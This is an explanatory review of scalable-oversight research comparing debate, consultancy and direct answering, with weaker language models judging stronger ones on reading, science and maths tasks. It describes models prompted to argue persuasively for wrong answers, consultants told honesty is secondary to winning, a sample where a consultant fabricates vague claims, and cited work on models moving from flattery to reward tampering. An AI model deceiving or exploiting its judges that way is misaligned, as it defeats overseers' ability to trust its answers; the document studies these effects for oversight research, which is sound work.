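# Weak language models as judges of stronger ones: debate, consultancy and direct answering across task types

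## Why weak models are set to judge stronger ones

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at a task. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ask that a solution keep working after models reach roughly human level. No AI system broadly exceeded human ability when they wrote, so researchers have had to build small imitations of the situation. In one common imitation, a weaker language model stands in for the human supervisor and a stronger one for the advanced AI. Experimenters use questions with known answers and count how often the weaker model ends up with the right one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind ran the largest experiment of this kind, reported in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

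### Where human feedback runs out

Developers of language models rely heavily on human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and developers fit a second model to predict those scores, then adjust the first model until its outputs earn high predicted scores. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. In a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of an AI that writes a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. A reader who does not understand the science cannot give it useful feedback.

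Models that learn to exploit inaccurate feedback may also move on to worse behaviour. Kenton and colleagues cite work in which language models first learned simple exploits, such as flattery, and went on to more serious ones, such as tampering with their own reward.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that AI systems should help the judge by arguing with each other. In their zero-sum game, two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim, which they treat as empirical, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, agents trained by playing against copies of themselves should learn that honesty is the winning strategy, even on questions the judge could never answer alone.

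Irving and colleagues' example of counting prime numbers shows how a short exchange can settle a very long computation. Alice states how many primes lie below a very large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob names that half. They repeat this with the half he names, and so on until they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. For a number with n binary digits, the dispute takes about n steps, although the full count covers 2ⁿ numbers. In their analogy from complexity theory, a judge with limited computing time who checks a single proposed answer can handle the class of problems called NP, while the same judge with a perfectly played debate can handle PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory and any amount of time,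 and it is believed to be much larger than NP. They do not expect real systems to get so far.

The original theory also required the honest side to be able to simulate a deterministic AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. These protocols also cover AI systems that behave randomly.

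None of this shows whether people judge well. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge might side with what he already believed or fail to follow the argument. Their first experiment used programs instead of people. Two players, which searched ahead for good moves, could see an image of a handwritten digit. The judge, an image classifier, could see only the six pixels the players chose to reveal. One player claimed the true digit and the other a false one. The classifier recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the players picked the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images, where winning meant beating all nine possible false claims.

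AI systems that reason better than people were mostly unavailable, so Irving and colleagues compromised by hiding the picture from the judge. This gave the debaters an advantage in knowledge in place of an advantage in reasoning. Most of the later evidence on debate relies on the same substitution.

### Trials with people on a reading test

To test debate on people, an experimenter needs to know the right answer to a question that the judge cannot answer. Bowman and colleagues adopted a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2021. The experimenter picks a task at which the model is better than ordinary people and worse than experts. Ordinary people then work with the model, and experts mark the result only at the end. If a technique raises non-experts to expert level, there is some reason to hope that it would later raise experts above their own level. Bowman and colleagues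 replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that had an answer key. Their participants, who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant, scored about 10 percentage points above the assistant alone and up to 36 points above their own unaided results. The trial was small, with 100 questions per task and results from four people on each task.

One of its two tasks came from QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, many of them science fiction stories. QuALITY became the standard test for debate because a person is a non-expert before reading the story and an expert afterwards.

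Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for either the right answer or a wrong one to questions about a story, in at most 500 characters plus up to three excerpts. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. Depending on the condition, they could skim the story alone, the story with the excerpts, or the story with both the excerpts and the arguments. Workers were more accurate with the excerpts, but adding the arguments did not help. The published percentages depend on how the wrong option was chosen. On the roughly half of the questions where that option met both selection criteria, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of respondents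 said they mistrusted the arguments and chose to ignore them.

The writers in that study had not seen each other's arguments, and it seemed possible that debate needs rebuttal. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with ten paid writers, who wrote counter-arguments to the existing arguments. The 16 judges, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes per decision, could consult the story and could abstain. They were right in 74.8% of cases without arguments, 72.8% with arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences were not significant, and a scoring rule that rewarded caution did not change that conclusion.

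Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. Their judges never saw the story, only the passages that the debaters chose to quote. Judges could question the debaters and decided when to stop, so a debater always had to allow for another round. The debaters were also skilled, as 12 of the 19 participants were undergraduates on the New York University debate team. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who defends the right answer half of the time and the wrong one the other half. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04), and the debates were about a third shorter.

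Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 chose few useful quotes and was bad at deceiving judges. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended a wrong answer and 74% if it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

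These three studies can partly be read as two failures and then a success, with better debaters as the explanation. Michael and colleagues also credit the open-ended length, the judge's questions and the hidden text. But the studies tested different things as well, and I think this matters at least as much. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a person who can already skim the story and read the key excerpts, while Michael and colleagues tested whether an opposing expert helps a person who can see the story only through experts. Debate could easily help the second person and not the first. The 84% figure also needs a caveat, because the team added consultancy only in June 2023, some four months into data collection, so the two conditions did not run side by side throughout, though partial controls supported the result.

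### Putting a weaker model in the judge's chair

Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year, from first pilots to final results, to collect 413 sessions. Each person could judge only one question per story, because they then knew too much about the story to judge another.

Using a language model as judge removes both difficulties. The experimenter takes a question with two candidate answers, one of which is right according to the answer key. The stronger model writes arguments for the answer it is told to defend. The weaker model reads them and picks an answer, which the experimenter checks against the key. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the same judge can answer the same question alone, after a debate and after a consultancy. A researcher can also change the number of rounds or the wording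 of the instructions and rerun the experiment. Kenton and colleagues chose models as judges because they lower cost and speed up iteration. They were following Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), which had already reported promising results with language models in every role. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still pairs weak judges with stronger models.

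Using weak models in place of human judges depends on several assumptions. The broadest is that the gap between two existing models resembles the gap between people and a superhuman AI. A closely related assumption is that a weak model makes mistakes where a person would. Kenton and colleagues call it a key uncertainty whether humans could follow and accurately judge a superhuman system's arguments, and experiments with only model judges cannot resolve it.

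Michael's human judges began almost every debate close to fifty-fifty, because the stories were fictional and unfamiliar. A language model may have been trained on the same stories, as Michael and colleagues warned, and could answer from memory. This would raise its score when it answers alone and make debate look less useful than it is. Kenton and colleagues suspect another bias in the same direction, because developers train models to answer questions directly and seldom to weigh two opposing advocates.

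Developers have trained today's models to be honest, among other things, which may weaken the copy of the stronger model that has to defend a false answer. If that copy argues poorly, consultancy looks safer than it would with a more capable liar, which is probably what happened with GPT-4. Finally, in most of this work researchers only prompt the models to debate (the inference-only setting), whereas the 2018 theory is about agents trained until neither can improve its play. Accuracy under prompting is at best indirect evidence of what such training would produce.

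### The 2024 comparison

By early 2024 nearly all of the evidence came from experiments on QuALITY that handicapped the judge by hiding the text. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the most prominent study with model debaters, also used this setup. Dan Valentine, one of its authors, noted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, that they had tested their headline result only on QuALITY, and said he would like to see someone try it on other datasets. In its slides for the ICML conference, the team listed moving from hidden information to real differences in capability as a next step.

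Kenton and colleagues set out to fill this gap. They argue that superhuman AI is likely to differ from people in areas including mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so a test where the judge only lacks a document covers just part of the difference. A document also makes judging easier, because a computer can check that a quotation appears in it. This advantage may not carry over to disputes about a step of reasoning, where there is often nothing comparable to check.

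They therefore assembled nine tasks. Three are reading tasks in which the judge cannot see the article. Five have no article and cover general academic knowledge, graduate-level science, common misconceptions, formal logic, and school mathematics worked out in code. The last has college-level questions that include images. Every question offers two answers. The team drew 128 questions for each task and made about five million calls to language models, or more than 4,000 per question. With only 128 questions, a judge that is right three times out of four on a single task has a 95% margin of error of roughly seven or eight points, and the main results pool the tasks by type.

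In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model and the strongest of the set, argued, and four models judged: Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google; OpenAI's GPT-3.5; Gemini 1.0 Pro; and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Using Gemini 1.5 Pro on both sides gives a case with no gap in ability, and the other three judges show what happens as the gap widens. The image task has only the no-gap case, because Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only one of the four that could take images as input.

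## Debate, consultancy and direct answering, and what comparing them shows

Kenton and colleagues tested the same judges on the same questions under several procedures and compared the scores. They adapted their prompts from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, so the two studies run debate and consultancy in nearly the same way. In the main comparison, the experimenters assign each strong model an answer to defend.

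An invented question shows how the procedures differ. A train covers the first half of its route at 40 km/h and the second half at 60 km/h. What is its average speed? Answer 1 is 50 km/h and answer 2 is 48 km/h. Answer 2 is correct because the train spends more time on the slow half, though answer 1 is tempting. On a 240 km route, the first half takes three hours and the second takes two, so the train averages 48 km/h over the five hours.

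### Direct answering

In direct answering, the judge model works alone. Its prompt describes it as an expert who has to find the correct answer. The prompt then gives the question, the two numbered answers and a reminder that their order is random. By default, the judge replies with "1" or "2" without writing any reasoning first. For the train question, it sees only the question and the answers "50 km/h" and "48 km/h".

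Judges choose between two answers, so guessing scores 50%. Several of the source datasets offer more than two answers, and Kenton and colleagues usually kept the correct one and picked a wrong one at random. A random wrong answer is often easier to rule out than the most tempting one, which is the kind Michael and colleagues used. This probably raises the scores of unaided judges, leaving a strong model less room to help them.

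On the reading tasks, a judge answering directly either reads the whole article or works without it, guessing or relying on what it already knows. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* calls these the expert judge and the naive judge, and treats them as the best and worst cases a judge can expect. A weak judge could in principle beat the expert judge if a strong model pointed it to a passage it would have misread on its own.

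### Consultancy

In consultancy, one strong model defends one of two answers while the judge questions it. Kenton and colleagues give the consultant the question, both answers and the answer it must defend. They ask it to persuade a judge who may know less than it does, in at most 150 words a turn. Before each turn, the consultant privately restates its position and why it must not concede, then works out its argument. The judge sees only the argument. They also remind the consultant that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

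The judge is told which answer the consultant is defending and, in its prompt, that this answer may be correct or incorrect. The judge writes a question after each of the consultant's first two turns and picks an answer after the third.

Suppose the consultant has to defend 50 km/h. It might write that the route has two equal halves, so the two speeds count equally. The judge might ask whether the train spends the same time on each half. The consultant could reply that the question divides the route by distance, so time doesn't matter. When the judge decides, it has the question, the two answers, three short arguments for 50 km/h and its own two questions, but no argument for 48 km/h unless it works one out itself.

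The experimenters then run the question again with a consultant that has to defend 48 km/h. This consultant does the calculation with three hours and two hours, and the judge sees only the new exchange. Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy, assigned the consultant one answer at random in each session. Running both assignments on every question removes the variation caused by random assignment.

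A consultant arguing for a false answer cannot refuse to reply, because a judge would take the refusal as a sign of lying. It has to improvise, and judges sometimes notice. In one sample from Kenton and colleagues, the question is when an AI first beat a professional at Go, and the consultant must defend 1996 against the correct option, 2016. The judge asks for the names of the program and the player it beat. The consultant names a program called Handtalk but no player, and says that the records are hard to find. The judge remarks that the claim has become vaguer and asks again, gets another general reply, and chooses 2016. Gemini 1.5 Pro was both consultant and judge in this sample, and a weaker judge might not have pressed the point.

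Some lines in the consultancy prompts do not fit the procedure. On reading tasks, the consultant is told to point out when its opponent has quoted nothing, although it has no opponent. On tasks without an article, the judge is still warned about unverified quotations. This is probably harmless for the stronger judges, but it may have confused Gemma 7B, the weakest.

### Debate

In debate, two copies of the strong model defend opposite answers. Alice always defends answer 1 and Bob always defends answer 2. They argue for three rounds, again with private planning and at most 150 words a turn. In each round both write at the same time and can see only the earlier rounds, so Bob cannot reply to Alice's opening argument until round two. In round two, each debater starts its private planning by listing the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument. In round three, each starts by listing the opponent's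 criticisms and then prepares an answer to them.

Each debater writes four drafts of every turn. Gemini 1.5 Pro picks the most persuasive, using a prompt based on the judge's own, and only that draft enters the transcript. Kenton and colleagues call this best-of-4 and intend it as a rough substitute for training a model to win debates. The judge asks no questions during a debate, because *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* had found that questions from the judge did not improve accuracy.

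On the train question, Alice opens by saying that the halves are equal and that the average of 40 and 60 is 50. Bob opens with a 240 km route that takes five hours. In round two Alice objects that Bob has made up a distance that the question does not give. Bob replies that Alice has given equal weight to two speeds that the train holds for different lengths of time. In round three Bob can show that the distance does not matter, because doubling it also doubles the time. The judge receives the question, both answers, a note of who defends which, and all six arguments. Bob has supplied the method, so the judge has to check that 120 km at 40 km/h takes three hours and that 240 divided by five is 48.

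Debate takes many more model calls than consultancy or direct answering. Direct answering takes one call per question. A consultancy takes six (three arguments, two questions and a verdict), so the two consultancy runs take twelve. A debate takes 31, because each of its six turns needs four drafts and a selection, and the judge's answer takes one more call.

The experiment also treats debaters and consultants differently in ways unrelated to having an opponent. A debate can contain 900 words of argument and a consultancy only 450. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* avoided this by giving consultants 300 words a turn, and Michael and colleagues also doubled the consultant's limit. Kenton and colleagues describe choosing among four drafts only for debate, and the advice about winning and honesty appears only in the consultants' prompts. Length and drafting probably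 matter little, since accuracy hardly changed when the team cut the rounds, or the drafts, to one. The team did not test removing the advice about honesty, so its effect is harder to rule out. If the advice makes consultants bolder in defending false answers, it adds to debate's lead over consultancy.

### The arithmetic of the coin-flip consultant

The consultant defends the right answer in half of the runs and the wrong answer in the other half, so the judge's accuracy under consultancy is the mean of its accuracy in the two halves. The table shows this calculation for four imaginary judges.

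| Judge | Correct when the consultant defends the right answer | Correct when the consultant defends the wrong answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always believes the consultant | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Never believes the consultant | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ignores the consultant and is 80% accurate alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Is 80% accurate alone but defers to the consultant half the time, whatever the argument | 90% | 40% | 65% |

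A judge that always believes the consultant and a judge that never does are both right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. A judge gains from a consultant only if it believes the consultant more often when the consultant is right than when the consultant is wrong.

The last row shows why consultancy can leave a judge less accurate than it would be with no help. The judge is right on 80% of the half of questions it answers on its own, but on only 50% of the half where it defers, because the consultant is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%. In general, a judge with accuracy *p* on its own that defers on a share *d* of questions scores (1 − *d*)*p* + *d*/2, so deferring lowers its accuracy by *d*(*p* − ½).

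How much accuracy the judge loses by deferring therefore depends on how much it knew to begin with. On a story it has not read, *p* is close to one half, so it loses almost nothing. On a school mathematics problem, *p* may be high, and deferring loses much more. Consultancy should therefore be harder to beat on reading tasks than on tasks where the judge can see everything, even if the consultants are equally skilled.

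Consultancy lowers accuracy less when the judge defers mainly on hard questions, as a sensible judge would, than when it defers at random. Suppose a judge is always right on the easier half of the questions and right 60% of the time on the harder half. Alone, it is again 80% accurate. If it defers only on the hard questions, it scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, so consultancy lowers its accuracy by 5 points instead of 15.

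The real scores can be broken down in the same way. With human consultants, judges in the study by Michael and colleagues were right 74% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the consultant defended a wrong answer. If the two assignments were equally common, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, model judges questioning the strongest consultants were right only 54% of the time. On the same assumption, these consultants persuaded the judge only 8 percentage points more often when defending the right answer than when defending a wrong one.

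### What each comparison can establish

When judges do better in debate than in consultancy, it is probably because an opponent helps them against a model that may be defending a falsehood. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of judges' errors in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opposing debater would also know where that evidence was and would quote it. An opponent helps against flawed reasoning too. A commenter on *Open consultancy*, a 2024 post by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, observed that he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge might accept either argument alone, but would have to choose between them after seeing both.

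Debate can beat consultancy without making the judge more accurate than it would be alone. If a judge is 80% accurate alone and 65% accurate with a consultant, and Alice's and Bob's arguments in a debate cancel out, the judge falls back on its own opinion and scores 80%. Debate then beats consultancy by 15 points only because the consultant lowered the judge's accuracy, whereas the debate gave the judge no single confident voice to defer to.

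Comparing debate with direct answering shows whether the strong models' help is useful. If a judge scores 80% alone and 80% after a debate, a developer might as well ask the judge directly and save 30 model calls per question. A score of 88% after the debate would mean that the strong models had given the judge something it lacked. Kenton and colleagues therefore put more weight on this comparison. They would count it as strong evidence for debate if judges did significantly better after a debate than when answering alone without the article, and as even stronger evidence if judges did as well after a debate as when they read the article themselves.

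The difficulty of this test depends on the task. When the judge must answer questions about an article it cannot see, its accuracy starts near 50%, and a few accurate quotations may be enough to help it. When the task involves no article, the judge lacks only skill and may already be right most of the time. If debate does not help on such a task, the debaters may be no better than the judge at the problem, or they may be better but unable to make the judge understand why an answer is right. The judges' training in direct answering may also bias the comparison.

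Kenton and colleagues use a paired permutation test to check whether a gap between two procedures could be due to chance. The same judge answers the same questions under both procedures. The test randomly swaps the two results within each question, repeats this 10,000 times, and counts how often a gap at least as large as the real one appears. They call a gap significant if this happens less than 5% of the time. Pairing matters with samples this small because it keeps a run of easy questions from favouring one procedure.

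### Whether consultancy is a fair baseline

Michael and colleagues defend consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. A model trained with RLHF may learn to mislead its raters without anyone intending it. In consultancy, the experimenter causes this deliberately by having the model argue for the wrong answer half of the time. The researchers accept that a real model may be right far more often than that.

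Coin-flip assignment is the "worst case" only in a narrow sense, because the judge learns nothing about whether 50 km/h is right from the fact that the consultant defends it, and has to rely on the argument and the replies. If a consultant defended the wrong answer every time, a judge who trusted it would score 0%, but a judge who found this out could score 100% by always choosing the other answer.

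Consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a conversation with the same structure. But an ordinary assistant defends an answer it arrived at itself, which is often right, so some trust in it is reasonable. In the experiments, the side the consultant argues for is no evidence of which answer is correct.

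Kenton and colleagues adopted the worst-case argument but are cautious about what a win over consultancy means. They think consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant has an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer.

Roger argued that researchers should stop using coin-flip consultancy as the baseline. In his view, it is like a one-round debate with one side removed at random, so it is almost always worse than debate and could do better only if irrelevant material distracted the judge. He proposed comparing debate with open consultancy, in which the model picks the side it defends.

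A researcher who had worked on the consultancy experiments replied under the post that nobody meant the 50/50 version for practical use, only as a way to make judge accuracies comparable. If experimenters compared debate, with assigned sides, to an assistant that is right 90% of the time, a judge could score 90% by agreeing with everything the assistant says, without supervising it, and would have no equivalent shortcut in the debate. The two scores would then reflect different starting points as well as different methods. A 50/50 start gives the judge as little initial information as possible, which makes it easier to see how much each method adds. The researcher agreed that open consultancy was a good baseline, but thought it should be compared with an open form of debate.

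Roger accepted this in part. He was willing to call coin-flip consultancy a "debugging baseline", useful to people trying to make debate work, but thought it less useful for finding the best way to get answers from an untrusted expert. This seems right. Comparing debate with coin-flip consultancy isolates the effect of adding an opponent, apart from differences in word limits and prompts. But no developer would choose to supervise a model by making it argue for random answers, so debate's lead over coin-flip consultancy is a poor reason to adopt debate.

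*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) raises a different objection, that judge accuracy relative to consultancy is the wrong thing to measure. If the aim is to train honest models, the measure should show whether a model scores higher when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. The benchmark therefore uses the agent score difference, which is the first score minus the second.

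How far this departs from accuracy depends on how the judge awards the score. If a model gets one point when the judge picks its answer and none otherwise, the difference is always twice the judge's accuracy minus one, in both debate and consultancy. An accuracy of 65% gives a difference of 0.3, and the two measures rank the procedures the same way. This relation no longer holds when the score depends on the judge's confidence. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer. Judges who are 60% and 90% sure of the truth both count as correct, but the honest debater's lead under this score is about 0.6 with the first and about 3.2 with the second. A model in training would have a much stronger incentive to tell the truth to the second judge, which accuracy does not measure.

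## Reading tasks in which the judge cannot see the text

An experimenter can make any model a non-expert by withholding a document from it. Researchers call this information asymmetry. The debaters and consultants read a text that contains the answer, and the judge decides from their arguments about it. The judge doesn't have to be a weaker model. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* gives the example of GPT-4-Turbo in every role, where the judge's only disadvantage is that it has not read the text.

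That study hid the text from the judge for practical reasons. A judge that sees everything can ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge. In early trials of this sort, GPT-4 debated in front of the weaker Claude 2, and the judge's answers did not improve. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments. Hiding the text forced the judge to use the debate and let the researchers use their strongest model as the judge.

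### The three reading tasks

Kenton and colleagues included QuALITY, a set of hard questions about stories, to compare their results with earlier work. They give the length of its texts as about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Their questions came from a set of 400 that Khan's team had already filtered. Everyone who read the story without a time limit had answered these questions correctly, but fewer than half of those given only 45 seconds had. The wrong answer to each question is the one that readers of the story rated the best distractor, and a debater can usually find something in the story that seems to support it.

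BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles. The articles are shorter than the QuALITY stories, which makes experiments faster. But a language model judge has probably already learned many of the facts, so it may not need the article. Kenton and colleagues recommend BoolQ as a quick check before researchers try a new model or procedure on harder tasks.

They built the remaining task from GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions so that the answers would be hard to find with a web search. In GPQA-extractive, the debaters also receive an expert's detailed explanation of the correct answer and take their quotations from it. Kenton and colleagues accept that this makes GPQA much simpler, though they still found it hard enough for the models of 2024. Oddly, one debater has to defend the wrong answer with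 quotations from a text that explains why the other answer is right. They also use GPQA without the explanation as one of their closed tasks.

### The quotation checker

On all three tasks, debaters and consultants put their quotations between special markers. A program labels each marked passage as verified if its exact words appear in the article, and as unverified otherwise. The judge's prompt explains the labels and tells the judge not to trust unverified passages. Words in ordinary quotation marks, outside the markers, also count as unverified. The equivalent check in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* ignores punctuation and capitalization. Kenton and colleagues also changed "quote" to "passage" in the prompts, because models told to give quotes tended to copy lines of dialogue and had nothing to copy in articles without characters.

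One of the BoolQ debates that Kenton and colleagues print shows how literal the check is. The question is whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct, and the correct answer is no. The debater for "true" quoted the article's statement that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct, but replaced some words with dots. The program found no such string and marked the passage unverified. The debater for "false" quoted the same statement in full. Neither had invented anything, but they disagreed about what the statement implied. The first argued that the cystic duct is a constituent of the common bile duct and therefore the same thing, and the second argued that two ducts which merge into a third must be distinct from it.

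String matching can confirm that a quotation is real but not that the reasoning built on it is sound. *GRACE* (2026), a project on legal reasoning with Canadian statutes, notes this limit in its own checker and therefore adds a model that reads the whole act and scores the reasoning. A judge in a hidden-text debate cannot read the whole text, so it has to assess the reasoning from the passages that the debaters chose.

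The labels also work only if the judge pays attention to them. Khan's team found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite being told not to.

### Khan and colleagues on QuALITY

In the main experiment of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the arguments for both debate and consultancy. It produced 16 drafts of each argument, and a second copy, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive. Both procedures ran for three rounds. The model judges read each transcript twice, with the answers swapped the second time, because they tended to favour one position.

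The team also recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. The selection did not use the answer key. In the final test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. In some sessions they could question the models, and in others they only read a finished transcript.

| Procedure | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
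| Direct answering without the story | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Direct answering with the story | 92.5% | not measured |

The team took its 89% figure for people with access to the story from the researchers who built QuALITY. The team expected readers to do at least that well on its own questions, since it had kept only those that every untimed reader got right. The human score without the story comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the 60% and 88% in the table are less directly comparable than they appear. The model scores come from the same 47 questions that the people judged. On the larger set of 400 questions, debate again beat consultancy with every model judge, and it closed about 60% of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it.

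Consultancy helped human judges much more than model judges. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael remarked that the model judge in this study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. That much trust keeps a judge's score close to 50%, so debate's 28-point lead over direct answering without the story is better evidence that debate is useful than its 22-point lead over consultancy.

People also had a fair idea of when they were right, while model judges were overconfident. When people read a finished debate, they were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

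The team read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong verdicts by human judges and recorded the causes, sometimes several for one verdict. In 74% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. After debates, the most common cause, at 67%, was that the debater defending the right answer chose its quotations badly, often leaving out a line from the story that would have settled the question. The judge's own faulty logic contributed to only 4% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy and 2% of those after debate.

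The team then tested how much of the help came from the quotations. They compared transcripts that contained only quotations, only arguments, and both, with GPT-4-Turbo as debater, consultant and judge. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone, which beat quotations and arguments together by a wide margin. Free text made it easier for a model defending a wrong answer to lie and persuade the judge. The team kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find such transcripts more natural to read and because they are closer to how language models are really used.

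### The result across three tasks

Kenton and colleagues found the same ranking with different models on their three reading tasks. Three of their four judges (GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy or when answering directly without the article. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did no better after a debate than it did alone. All four were most accurate when they read the article themselves. Kenton and colleagues plot these accuracies without printing the values, so the ranking is more certain than the size of any gap.

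The articles were short enough for every judge to read, and even Gemma 7B, a weak model, did best when it had the article. It was less accurate when it instead saw a debate between two copies of a much stronger model, which limits what debate achieved here. The debaters passed on only part of what the article contained, and the debater defending the wrong answer added misleading material. Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is best to use information directly, even when the judge is a weak model.

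### Why debate helps when the text is hidden

The usual explanation assumes three things. The judge lacks a fact that would settle the question. Each debater, trying to win, presents the facts that favour its answer, and together they present most of what matters. The checker stops them from inventing facts. If all three are true, the judge receives a short selection of genuine passages from both sides and only has to weigh them.

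**The judge lacks a fact.** This is clearly true on QuALITY, since model judges without the story scored 48%, no better than guessing. A more capable judge would probably not have done much better. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), models of increasing ability had to say whether a source supported each of 1,100 claims. Models that could not see the source hardly improved with ability, and their balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) changed by at most 0.022 between the least and most capable. In another of the paper's tests, a judge without the article wrongly flagged 80% of the correct sentences and had a balanced accuracy of 0.565, close to chance. With the article, it wrongly flagged 31% and had a balanced accuracy of 0.769.

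BoolQ is a weaker case because a judge that already knows some anatomy, for example, does not need a quotation to tell the cystic duct from the common bile duct. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which modelled its debates on those of Kenton and colleagues, found that results on QuALITY changed with the general ability of the judges and debaters, while results on BoolQ were mostly flat. We would expect this if judges answered many BoolQ questions from memory, but also if the questions were simply easy. Kenton and colleagues say that BoolQ showed many of the same overall patterns as the harder tasks. This suggests that debate can help a judge with some knowledge of the subject, but it does not show how much of the help came from the hidden text.

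GPQA shows that the premise is incomplete. When the judge answers directly without the explanation, it sees only a question and two possible answers in both versions of the task. The versions differ in the information the debaters have. Khan's team had tried debate on plain GPQA and found that GPT-4, which answered less than 40% of the questions correctly, lacked the knowledge to build a persuasive argument. An expert's explanation gives the debaters that knowledge. On the closed tasks as a group, which include plain GPQA, weak judges gained little or nothing from debate over answering alone. So for debate to help, the judge has to lack a fact that the debaters have.

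Comparing the two versions of GPQA cannot show which effect of the explanation helps, because the explanation gives the debaters the correct answer, gives them a text to quote from, and brings in the checker. It also favours the honest debater. An expert wrote it to establish the correct answer, so the honest debater may only have to quote its conclusion, whereas a QuALITY story was not written to answer the question and contains passages that seem to support the distractor. If debate does much better on GPQA-extractive than on plain GPQA, the honest debater's advantage is probably a large part of the reason.

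**Each side brings out the facts that favour it.** The human experiment supports this. Judges' most common error in consultancy was failing to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This error did not occur in debates, where an opponent with the same story could supply the evidence. But debaters who want to win can still fail to find the best passage, and many of the quotations were badly chosen. The researchers also only prompted the models to win, so the premise describes the models' instructions better than their incentives.

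The judge did best when it saw only the debaters' quotations, which fits this premise well, since debaters could then contribute only their choice of passages. BoolQ fits less well because a short article may contain only one relevant passage. In the cystic duct debate, for example, both sides quoted the same statement. In such cases an opponent offers a second interpretation of the evidence but no new evidence.

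The checker makes the facts trustworthy, and the drop in accuracy when GPT-4-Turbo had to argue without quotations is direct evidence of this. Khan et al. point out that without a checker, a debater could make up a story in which its answer was correct, and a judge who had not read the real one could not tell. This would affect QuALITY most, because the judge can't use general knowledge to rule out an invented plot, whereas on BoolQ a judge might recognise an invented fact as false.

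Debaters can mislead with genuine quotations, since long stories give them many chances to quote selectively. Khan's team name this as an advantage of QuALITY because it allows realistic deception. Some answers also don't rest on any single passage. In 26% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it depended on large inferences beyond the text.

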